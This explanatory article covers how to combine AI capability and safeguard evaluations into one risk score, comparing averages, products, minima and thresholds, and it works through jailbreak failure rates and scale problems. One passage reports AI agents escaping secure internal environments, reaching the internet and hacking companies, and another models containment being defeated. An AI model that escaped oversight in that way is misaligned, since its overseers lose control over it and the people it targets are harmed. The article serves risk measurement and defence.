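# How to combine capability and safeguard measurements into one AI risk score

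## What a combined score joins, and why the formula matters

An AI risk score is a number or grade that expresses how dangerous an AI model is. Many scores combine two measurements: how much harm the model could cause, or help someone cause, if nothing stopped it, and how well its safeguards prevent that harm. Government institutes, companies and independent research groups now measure both, and some publish the result as one figure. The formula for combining the measurements can average them, multiply them, keep only the worse of the two, or use a high reading on one to set a requirement for the other. Two people who agree on every measurement can still rank the same models differently if they use different formulas.

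Risk here has its usual meaning, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". Capability and safeguard measurements each provide part of the evidence for a risk, but neither is a risk in this sense.

### Capability evaluations and safeguard evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a field where skill can do damage, such as biology, chemistry or computer hacking. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared two groups of people without a scientific background who wrote step-by-step laboratory instructions (protocols) for recovering a virus. One group worked with leading AI models and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as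 high in the group with the models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Researchers call this an uplift study because it measures how much the model improves on what people could do without it.

A model's result on a capability evaluation depends partly on its scaffolding, the instructions and software tools through which it acts. When the institute improved the scaffolding of one leading model without changing the model itself, performance on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. A measured capability is therefore closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on what the model can do.

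A safeguard evaluation instead tests a model's safeguards, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes as the technical measures that stop a model from producing dangerous output even when someone is trying to extract it. They include training the model to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It tested two models, released six months apart, with requests related to biological misuse. The experts got past the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a vulnerability that was already public, but they needed more than 7 hours and a new attack for the second.

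FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reports the same kind of result in dollars. In July 2026 it estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 for an attack that worked in every domain tested. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools. An expert would probably find more jailbreaks.

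Neither measurement can replace the other. The UK AI Security Institute warns that compliance alone may not indicate risk, because a model that complies with a harmful request may still give an answer that is wrong or that a novice cannot use. The institute has also found universal jailbreaks that extract information about as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards, so an attacker who gets past the safeguards gains nearly all of the model's capability.

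Capability is also a poor predictor of safeguard strength. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard capability benchmark, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort a developer puts into them. Very capable models can therefore have strong or weak safeguards, and a score based on capability alone would miss the difference.

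Together, the two measurements describe residual risk, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". For an AI model, those measures are its safeguards. Residual risk may be low for a very capable model because its safeguards almost always hold, and it may also be low for a weak model with no safeguards because the model can do little harm. The formula determines whether a score treats these two cases as equally safe.

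### Who wants one number

The most visible use of a combined score is to rank models. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that grades 18 models from F- to A+ using 19 benchmarks. It is meant for people outside the field, such as journalists and policy analysts, who can't easily check claims about model safety. The index combines a safety score with a measure of general capability, and visitors use a slider to choose how much capability counts. Moving the slider can substantially change the grades and the order of the models.

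Other rankings compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives AI companies letter grades for their safety and security practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' written plans for managing severe risks. Those scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Both rankings score what companies do or promise, so a good score does not show that a particular model is safe.

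A second group of users wants to follow a trend. Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that covers models from 15 developers and computes a Capability Score, a Safety Score and a Risk Index in each of four domains. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, published with the platform's report for the third quarter of 2025, says that the highest Risk Index reached by any model had risen over the past year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control (AI systems escaping human direction). Percentage changes like these require the distances between scores to be meaningful, as well as the order of the models, which is all a ranking needs.

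Another decision is whether to release a model, and with what protections. Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations for such highly consequential decisions. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Release decisions require a threshold for acceptable risk, which a ranking does not provide, because the safest of ten models may still be too dangerous to release. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard of this kind for safeguards, which governments could write into their purchasing rules.

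### The vocabulary of combined scores

Statisticians were combining measurements into single figures long before anyone scored AI models, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for people who compare countries on things like competitiveness or sustainable development. It gives ten steps for building a score, from defining what it should measure to presenting the result. One step is to test how much the result depends on the builder's choices.

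A composite indicator is one number built from several separate measurements by a stated formula, called the aggregation rule. Here the rule has two inputs, each running from 0 to 1. The capability score, c, measures how far a model could cause or assist a given harm if nothing stopped it. The safeguard score, s, measures how reliably the protections prevent that harm. The safeguard failure rate, 1 − s, is the share of cases in which they do not prevent it, so safeguards with s = 0.9 fail in one case out of ten.

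Compensation means that a good result on one measurement makes up for a bad result on another. In an AI risk score, this usually means that strong safeguards make up for dangerous capability, and the builder has to decide whether to allow it. Any formula that allows compensation has a rate of exchange, which is how much extra capability one extra point of safeguards offsets while the score stays the same. For example, if the score doesn't change when capability (c) and safeguards (s) both rise by 0.1, the rate at that point is one for one. A formula has this rate even if its builder never considered it, and few published scores state it.

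A score's direction is whether a higher number means more risk or more safety. Inputs must have the same direction before anyone combines them, but a higher c means more risk and a higher s means more safety. A score in which high means risky therefore uses c and 1 − s. In the index by Emmerson and colleagues, high means safe, so they keep the safety score as it is and replace c with 100 − c on their scale. They also reverse the score on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons, because a correct answer shows that the model has hazardous knowledge. Of the 21 dashboard users they surveyed, 20 said the score's direction was clear to them, but only 10 said they understood what the score does not represent.

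The OECD handbook describes a long dispute over whether to combine measurements at all. Aggregators hold that a summary figure captures something real and gets the attention of the press and policy makers. Non-aggregators would publish only the separate measurements, mainly because they consider the choice of weights arbitrary. The handbook does not try to settle the dispute, but it warns that a composite indicator may disguise serious failings in one dimension if its construction is not transparent. This warning applies directly to AI, where the failing could be a safeguard that a stranger can defeat for $58.

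### Four models, five rules

Four invented models make the differences between formulas visible. Each has a capability score and a safeguard score, written as (c, s):

- Model A (0.9, 0.9) is highly capable and well protected.
- Model B (0.5, 0.5) is middling on both counts.
- Model C (0.1, 0.1) can do little harm and has hardly any protection.
- Model D (0.9, 0.1) is as capable as A and as poorly protected as C.

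The numbers here are already on a scale from 0 to 1, but real evaluations give results in odds, hours and dollars, which are difficult to convert to that scale. The table applies five rules to the four models. In the first four rows, a higher number means more risk. The fifth rule gives a verdict instead of a number: a model with a capability score of 0.7 or more must have a safeguard score of at least 0.95.

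| Rule | A (0.9, 0.9) | B (0.5, 0.5) | C (0.1, 0.1) | D (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of c and 1 − s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Product c(1 − s) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Smaller of c and 1 − s | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Larger of c and 1 − s | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| c of 0.7 or more requires s of 0.95 | fail | pass | pass | fail |

Model A is among the safest of the four if the builder multiplies the two values, and among the most dangerous if the builder takes the larger one. Under the last rule, A and D both fail, although A's safeguards hold nine times out of ten and D's only once. The mean gives A, B and C the same score. Multiplying gives B nearly three times A's risk, but taking the larger value makes B the safest of the four. When a change in the formula, weights or scale makes two models swap places like this, statisticians call it a rank reversal.

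The rules agree only on the position of D. D is at least as capable as each of the other models and no better protected than any of them, so any sensible rule has to put it last or tied for last. Capability and safeguard quality both rise from C to B to A, and the measurements alone cannot settle whether the better safeguards make up for the greater capability. Concordia AI's Risk Pareto Frontier is the set of models for which no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. It identifies the models that deserve most concern without specifying how much safety offsets a given increase in capability, so it cannot rank them.

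Getting the direction of a measurement wrong does more damage than any of these choices. If someone averages c and s without reversing s, and still reads a high result as risky, A gets 0.9, B and D both get 0.5, and C gets 0.1. A then looks the most dangerous even though it has the best safeguards, and the model that is actually most dangerous gets a middling score.

Trends also depend on the formula. Suppose the developer of B trains a new version that raises the capability score to 0.9 and leaves the safeguard score at 0.5. The mean rises 40%, from 0.5 to 0.7. The product rises 80%, from 0.25 to 0.45, and the larger of the two values also rises 80%, from 0.5 to 0.9. The smaller value stays at 0.5, so anyone tracking risk with it would see no change. Under the threshold rule, the old version passes and the new one fails, and the developer would have to raise the safeguard score from 0.5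 to 0.95 before release.

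## Working out how capability and safeguard failure produce harm

A builder can choose among these rules more easily after writing down how the harm would come about. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide this work into a scenario, which sets out the causal steps from a source of danger to harm, and an estimate of how likely and how severe the outcome is. They treat a capability score as an input to the risk model rather than its output, because the score doesn't specify who would use the capability, against what target or by what route. The scenario also narrows the choice of formula, because steps that must all happen combine differently from steps where any one is enough.

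### From a chain of events to a product

Misuse has the simplest chain. Someone seeks a model's help with an attack, the safeguards fail, the attack succeeds with that help, and damage follows. All of these steps have to happen, so the builder multiplies:

expected harm = attempts × chance that safeguards fail × chance of success given the model's help × severity

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year, the safeguards fail in 10% of them, 5% of the assisted attacks succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. Then 100 attempts get through, 5 succeed, and the expected harm is $50 million a year. Halving either the failure rate or the chance of success halves the expected harm.

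This figure overstates the model's part, because some attackers would succeed without it. If an unaided attack succeeds 1% of the time, the 900 attempts that the safeguards stop still lead to 9 successes, for a total of 14. Without the model there would have been 10, so the model adds 4. With N attempts, severity H, and chances of success p₀ without the model and p₁ with it:

total harm = N × H × p₀ + N × H × (1 − s) × (p₁ − p₀)

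The part before the plus sign is background risk, which safeguards on the model cannot reduce, and the rest is the risk the model adds. If two models face the same attackers and could cause the same damage, N and H are equal for both. If c also rises in proportion to p₁ − p₀, their risks differ only through c(1 − s). This is the argument for a multiplicative score, and it requires c to measure the gain over what people could do without the model, as an uplift study does.

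*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a longer chain for one narrow scenario, in which a lone attacker deliberately starts an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people with the relevant education and money by the shares who could succeed in a laboratory, could overcome the practical obstacles outside it and would want to try, then by the chance that an epidemic takes hold and the deaths it would cause. The result is about 2,000 expected deaths a year at baseline, rising to 14,000 if AI systems pass two capability thresholds and nobody adds mitigations. The higher figure has a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 because multiplying six uncertain factors compounds the uncertainty. Righetti's AI scenario has no safeguard term. To add one, a builder would multiply the 12,000 extra deaths by 1 − s and leave the baseline 2,000 unchanged.

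The short formula c(1 − s) relies on assumptions that are often false in real cases. It treats safeguard failure and attack success as independent, so that people who get past the safeguards are no more skilled than people who don't. It holds the number of attempts fixed, regardless of the model's capability and safeguards. It also assumes that greater capability does not itself weaken the safeguards.

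Getting past the safeguards and succeeding with the model's help may not be independent, because skill helps with both. Suppose 10 of 100 attackers are skilled. Five of the skilled attackers and five of the other 90 get past the safeguards, so the overall safeguard failure rate is 10%. With the model's help, skilled attackers succeed 20% of the time and the others 1%, an average of 2.9% across all 100. Multiplying the two averages by 100 attackers gives 0.29 expected successes. Calculating each group separately gives 1.05, more than three times as many.

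Jailbreaks also differ in how useful they are to an attacker. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, their scope and how easy they are to use. A failure rate that counts each jailbreak once gives a narrow, hard-to-use jailbreak the same weight as a broad, easy one.

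### Repeated attempts

An attempt in the formula can mean a single message or an attacker's whole campaign, and the failure rates for the two are very different. If each try has a 1% chance of breaking the safeguards and the tries are independent, the chance that the safeguards hold through 100 tries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of breaking them at least once. In general, a failure rate of f per try becomes 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ over n independent tries.

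Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the measured chance that one attempt breaks a model, based on the company's own single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. The table shows these rates for three models released or measured in November 2026 and extends them to 10 and 100 attempts, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Model and domain | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
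| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, chemical | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, biological | 3.3% | 29% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |

Gemini 4 Neon's biological safeguard failure rate is about twice GPT-6.2 Astra's on a single try, but the two rates are almost equal after 100 tries. If the models were equally capable, multiplying capability by the single-try failure rate would give Neon about twice Astra's risk, while using the 100-try rate would give them nearly the same risk.

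Real tries are not independent, so the last two columns are illustrations, not forecasts. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance, anyone who sent 1,260 would almost certainly get a break. Only 1,179 people (26%) got one, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Part of the gap may come from people who sent only a few messages, and part from the models, whose break rates ran from 0.3% to 11.4%. But we would also expect breaks to be this concentrated if some people are much better at producing them than others and can reuse a method once they have found it.

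An average rate hides this concentration. Suppose 100 attackers make 100 tries each, and 1% of all tries succeed. If the tries are independent, about 63 attackers succeed at least once, most of them only once or twice. If instead one attacker has a method that always works and the other 99 always fail, that attacker has all 100 successes. The expected number of successes is the same in both cases, so the formula gives the same answer, but the danger may differ. When a single harmful answer is enough, 63 successful attackers are worse than one. But Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes universal jailbreaks as a recipe for harmful processes that need many interactions with a model. For a project that needs 20 good answers, only the attacker with the reliable method has a real chance.

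Methods also spread between attackers and between models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unmodified on the new model. A failure rate that testers measured before such a method became public is weak evidence of the failure rate afterwards.

A builder can avoid much of the problem by measuring failure for a whole campaign of stated size, using measures such as the dollar costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* or a success rate within a fixed number of tries. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time with prompt injection, which means feeding a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. That figure comes directly from the tests, whereas converting it to a per-try rate of 6.7%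 requires assuming that the tries are independent.

### Safeguards that share a weakness

Developers stack safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, a strategy that Bengio and colleagues call defence-in-depth. If two layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail on 1% of attempts. If the same attacks defeat both, they fail together 10% of the time and the second layer adds no protection. The rate at which both fail equals the first layer's failure rate times the second layer's failure rate on attacks that got past the first. Testing each layer separately does not measure how often the second layer fails on those attacks, so testers have to attack all the layers together.

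Even a small shared weakness can nearly double how often both layers fail together. Suppose each layer still fails on 10% of attempts overall, but 1% of attempts use a disguise that defeats both, such as a language that neither covers. If all other failures are independent, both layers fail on 1.8% of attempts, compared with 1% if they had no shared weakness.

### When capability changes the other terms

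The number of attempts may rise with capability. In his AI scenario, Righetti assumes that more people would try if they knew that AI greatly improved their chances. If a model makes an attack five times as likely to succeed and also doubles the number of people who try, expected harm rises tenfold, but a score built on c alone rises only fivefold. Severity can also rise with capability, and then capability enters the product twice. Other dependencies make harm rise less. In Righetti's estimates, the number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold but the annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because people who gain the ability are less likely to try than those who already had it.

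Safeguards also move attempts to other models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* warns that robust safeguards give little practical security if there are highly capable, permissive open-weight models, whose internal parameters (weights) anyone can download. Suppose a model receives 1,000 attempts a year, its safeguards fail half the time, and 2% of assisted attacks succeed, so 10 succeed. If the developer cuts the failure rate to 5% and no attempts move elsewhere, successes fall to 1. But if 400 of the attempts move to an unprotected open model, where each has a 1% chance of success, the total across both models is 4.6. The first model's risk score falls by 90% if it ignores this movement, but total risk falls by only 54%.

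Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards at little cost with jailbreaks or further training. An open-weight model's safeguard score, s, should therefore be close to 0 against a determined user, no matter how often the released version refuses harmful requests.

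Theft could do the same to a closed model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a FAR.AI post about models from 2024, paired scores on a chemical knowledge test with the rate at which models complied with dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Multiplying knowledge by compliance gives about 0.36 for GPT-4o and at most 0.11 for o1. The post described o1 as apparently safe to offer through a controlled interface if OpenAI kept the weights secure. If a thief removed the refusals, o1's product would rise to at least 0.7. A builder can include the chance of theft in the failure rate. With a measured failure rate of 1% and a 5% chance that the weights leak, the rate becomes 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1, or about 6%.

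The UK AI Security Institute found only a weak relation between capability and safeguards across models, which gives some support for treating the two as separate in misuse. Loss of control is different because the model itself works against the protections, and the skills that make it dangerous can also help it escape. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

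Holding s fixed can be badly misleading. Suppose a model with c = 0.5 defeats its containment 1% of the time, for a product of 0.005, and its successor has c = 0.9. If the failure rate stayed at 1%, the product would be 0.009, an increase of 80%. If the successor's better hacking skills raise the failure rate to 20%, the product is 0.18, or 36 times the old one. A builder who reuses the earlier model's s would miss nearly all of that increase, so the safeguard test has to use the new model at full strength.

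### "And", "or" and the direction of the score

Engineers often draw the logic of a failure as a fault tree, one of the classical methods that Touzet and colleagues adapt to AI. The tree works back from the harm and joins its causes with "and" where all of them are necessary and with "or" where any one is enough. Misuse through a protected model is an "and" because the model must be able to help and the safeguards must fail. The builder therefore multiplies the risk factors c and 1 − s or takes their minimum.

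If c and 1 − s are probabilities, their product is the chance that both events happen when the events are independent. Their minimum is the highest that chance can be, reached when the less likely event never occurs without the other. For the earlier example of two layers that each failed 10% of the time, the product is 1% and the minimum is 10%. The minimum is therefore the cautious choice when the builder suspects a shared cause but can't measure it.

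An "or" rule suits a builder who finds either factor unacceptable alone. For example, a government might object to extreme capability however strong the safeguards are, because someone could steal the weights. It might also object to weak safeguards on any model, because the developer may reuse them on the next one. The score is then the maximum of c and 1 − s, or 1 − (1 − c)s if the builder treats the two factors as independent. If c and 1 − s are both 10%, the maximum is 10% and the second formula gives 19%.

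Reversing the direction of the score swaps these rules. The safety scores that correspond to c and 1 − s are 1 − c and s. Subtracting numbers from 1 reverses their order, so the smallest safety score belongs to the largest risk score:

min(1 − c, s) = 1 − max(c, 1 − s)

Taking the minimum of the risk scores therefore rates a model as dangerous only if both factors are bad, while taking the minimum of the safety scores does so if either is bad. Model A, with c = 0.9 and s = 0.9, gets 0.1 both ways, but this means low risk in the first case and very poor safety in the second. Multiplication has the same problem, since the product of A's risk scores and the product of its safety scores are both 0.09.

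| A model is dangerous if | Score where high means risk | Same rule where high means safety | Risk of A (0.9, 0.9) | Risk of B (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both factors are bad, independent | c(1 − s) | 1 − c(1 − s) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| both factors are bad, upper limit | min(c, 1 − s) | max(1 − c, s) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| either factor is bad, lower limit | max(c, 1 − s) | min(1 − c, s) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
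| either factor is bad, independent | 1 − (1 − c)s | (1 − c)s | 0.91 | 0.75 |

A is safer than B under both "and" rules and more dangerous under both "or" rules. If a published method specifies a minimum or a product but not whether higher inputs mean more or less risk, readers can't tell whether it is an "and" rule or an "or" rule.

### Expert estimates for a whole chain

Few people have tried to estimate how much safeguards reduce the overall risk of harm. One attempt is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates under different assumptions about AI capabilities and protective measures.

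The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies kept their leading models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

In this scenario AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the measures reduce that to 0.1 points, an implied cut of 89%. Total risk falls by only 68%, because most of the remaining risk is the baseline. Both percentages are calculated from the medians of separate forecasts, so there may be no individual expert who believed either one.

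Entering 0.89 as an AI model's safeguard score would be a mistake, because the figure covers DNA screening as well as the AI companies' own measures. Screening would also stop some attackers who never used AI. If it lowered the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would account for 0.2 percentage points of the remaining 0.4%, and the added risk would fall by 79%. The estimates are also judgements about measures that were hypothetical at the time, and the experts misjudged how soon some capabilities would arrive. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The institute has since launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, which uses AI models to update forecasts of catastrophic risk every week.

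A later survey from the institute bears on whether risk rises in proportion to capability. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Of the novices with access to AI models from summer 2025, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The forecasters also estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak at different success rates with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did.

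Each extra percentage point of success adds between 0.02 and 0.024 points of risk, which is close to a straight line. Extended down to zero success, the line still leaves a risk of about 0.2%. That matches the formula with a background term, in which only the added harm is proportional to capability. With the background included, a roughly fourfold rise in risk for a tenfold rise in success is consistent with a product. A builder has to include the background when stating total risk, but can leave it out when only ranking models, because it is the same for all of them.

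## Putting the measurements on scales the formula can use

The product c(1 − s) tracks risk only if a model that adds nothing to an attacker's chances has c = 0, and a model that adds twice as much as another has twice the c. Evaluations usually produce percentages of correct answers, hours of expert effort, and labels such as "high" or "critical", which rarely meet these conditions. A builder who puts them into a formula has to know how differences between these values correspond to differences in risk.

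### Order, distance and zero

An ordinal scale only ranks items. A company that rates capability as low, medium, high or critical could code the levels as 1, 2, 3 and 4 or as 1, 2, 10 and 50, and neither coding is more correct. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful, but the zero point is arbitrary. The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale has a true zero, so 20 kilograms is twice as heavy as 10 kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

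Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, call a composite index meaningful if its ranking stays the same under every legitimate change of scale. An interval scale allows replacing x with ax + b, where a is positive. A ratio scale allows only replacing x with ax, because its zero is fixed. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order.

Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* applies the test to Dutch pollution figures for 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The mean falls from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have eased. If phosphorus is measured in units a tenth the size, its figures become 3,060 and 3,100, and the mean rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, falls with either unit, because changing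 the unit multiplies both years' results by the same factor.

Changing the scale of a measurement can change how models rank on AI risk, depending on whether the formula adds or multiplies. If it adds c and 1 − s, shifting the zero of c leaves the ranking unchanged, since adding 0.1 to every model's c adds the same amount to every total. Stretching the scale of c gives capability more weight and may change the ranking. A sum therefore needs comparable units, meaning some reason to treat a step of 0.1 in c as worth a fixed number of steps in 1 − s. If the formula multiplies the two, stretching either scale leaves the ranking unchanged, but shifting its zero may change it, so both scales need true zeros.

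A minimum compares capability, c, directly with safeguard failure, 1 − s, so 0.4 on one scale has to be as bad as 0.4 on the other. If a model has c = 0.6 and 1 − s = 0.4, its minimum is 0.4, set by safeguard failure. Squaring only c lowers it to 0.36, so capability sets the minimum instead. Squaring both inputs would not change how models rank. A threshold depends only on the order of values on each scale, so a cut-off of 0.7 on c becomes 0.49 on c², and the same models pass.

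| What the builder can defend about c and 1 − s | Rule that gives a stable ranking or verdict |
|---|---|
| The order of models on each scale | Threshold on each |
| Equal numbers on the two scales are equally bad | Minimum or maximum |
| The units have a known exchange rate, whatever the zeros | Weighted sum |
| Both zeros are real, whatever the units | Product or geometric mean |

Some pairs of measurements fit none of the combining rules. Welsch reports that when two interval scales have unrelated units, a meaningful index can depend on only one of the variables. The same is true of an interval scale paired with an unrelated ratio scale, as in water quality indices that try to combine temperature with pollutant loads.

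### Two reversals

Suppose one test measures capability as the share of tasks a model completes, and a stricter one counts a task only if the model completes it twice in a row. If the tasks are equally hard and the tries independent, the stricter test gives c². The choice between them changes which of these two models has the higher mean risk:

| Model | c | 1 − s | Mean using c | Mean using c² |
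|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.525 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.535 |

Both tests rank Y as more capable. But squaring widens the capability gap from 0.20 to 0.24, and Y's safeguard failure is 0.22 lower.

Correcting capability scores for guessing can change which model the product c(1 − s) ranks as riskier. On a four-choice test, a model that knows nothing gets 25% right. Suppose model P has capability c = 0.9 and safeguard score s = 0.5, while model Q has c = 0.5 and s = 0.05. Their products are 0.45 and 0.475, so Q looks slightly riskier. Replacing c with (c − 0.25)/0.75 to remove the guessing rate lowers P's capability to 0.87 and Q's to 0.33. The products become 0.43 and 0.32, so P is now clearly riskier. The subtraction causes the reversal, since dividing by 0.75 raises both products by the same factor.

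A harm calculation needs zero to mean no gain over what people could do without the model, and even the corrected zero may not mean that. A capability score from the virology troubleshooting test would have been high in 2025, although the novices in the laboratory trial gained no measurable advantage from that year's models.

### Rescaling to a common range

Builders of composite scores usually convert raw results to a common scale before combining them. The OECD handbook uses average years of schooling in 23 countries, which range from 7.1 to 12, to show how much the choice of method matters. Finland's 10 years become 0.59 when rescaled to the observed range, (x − min)/(max − min). Its standard score, the distance from the mean in standard deviations, is 0.26. Dividing by a reference level, here the leading country's 12 years, gives 0.83.

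Only dividing by a reference level keeps the raw measurement's true zero, if it has one. Rescaling to the observed range gives the least capable model in the set a capability score of c = 0, so a formula that multiplies the factors gives it zero risk even if it can do real damage and has no safeguards. Standard scores are worse in a product because about half of them are negative. A model one standard deviation below average on both risk factors gets (−1) × (−1) = 1, the same score as a model one standard deviation above average on both.

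Ranges and averages also change when new models appear. The UK AI Security Institute's two jailbreak times were 10 minutes and 7 hours. If these set the range, the later model gets s = 1. If a third model then takes 70 hours to jailbreak, the 7-hour model's score drops to 0.10, although the model itself has not changed. On a logarithmic scale from 10 minutes to 70 hours, it would get 0.62. Welsch considers changing ranges unsuitable for comparisons over time and suggests fixed outside standards instead, though he adds that choosing them is always somewhat arbitrary.

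Even after fixing the range, a builder needs to estimate how long attackers would persist to convert hours into a failure rate. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the rise from minutes to hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement. If attackers were as skilled as the institute's experts, and half would persist for 10 minutes but a tenth for 7 hours, the failure rate would fall fivefold, from 50% to 10%. Converting an attack cost in dollars would require a similar estimate of attackers' budgets.

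Replacing raw results with ranks introduces another problem, because a model's rank total depends on which other models are in the list. Suppose one model has c = 0.9 and 1 − s = 0.1, and another has 0.5 and 0.3. Each is riskier on one input, so their rank totals tie. If a developer releases a third model with 0.7 and 0.05, it falls between them on capability only, and the 0.9 model now ranks as riskier than the 0.5 model, by 5 points to 4. Welsch gives an example with three pollutants where ranks show pollution rising from the first period to the second and from the second to the third, but a direct comparison of the third period with the first shows a fall.

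### The risk priority number

Engineers have long multiplied ranks that show only order. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a product could fail and ranks each from 1 to 10 on how severe it would be, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it would be to detect in time. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) describes the car industry's version, which multiplies the three ranks into a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. Teams address failures with higher numbers first. The detection rank is similar to 1 − s because it is high when the checks are likely to miss the problem.

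Franceschini and Galetto's *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (2001) proposed ranking failures directly from the qualitative ratings, without arbitrarily converting them to numbers. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* acknowledges that multiplying the ratings is easy but calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". A Quality Digest article, which refers readers to Wheeler's *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011), argues that multiplication assumes distances between scores, which subjective ranks don't have.

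Multiplying ranks can put failures in the wrong order. Suppose each step up in rank stands for a tenfold increase. A failure ranked 7 for severity and 2 for occurrence then has ten times the expected harm of one ranked 4 for both, but its ranks multiply to 14, against 16 for the other. Ranks of this kind are logarithms, so the engineer should have added them, which gives 9 and 8, the correct order.

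The scale also has gaps, because only 120 of its 1,000 values can occur. The highest are 1,000, 900, 810, 800, 729 and 720, so a difference of 100 points may come from a one-step change in one rank. Low ranks for occurrence and detection can offset a high severity rank. A failure with the maximum severity of 10 and ranks of 2 for occurrence and detection scores 40, while a mild failure with a severity of 3 and ranks of 4 for the other two scores 48.

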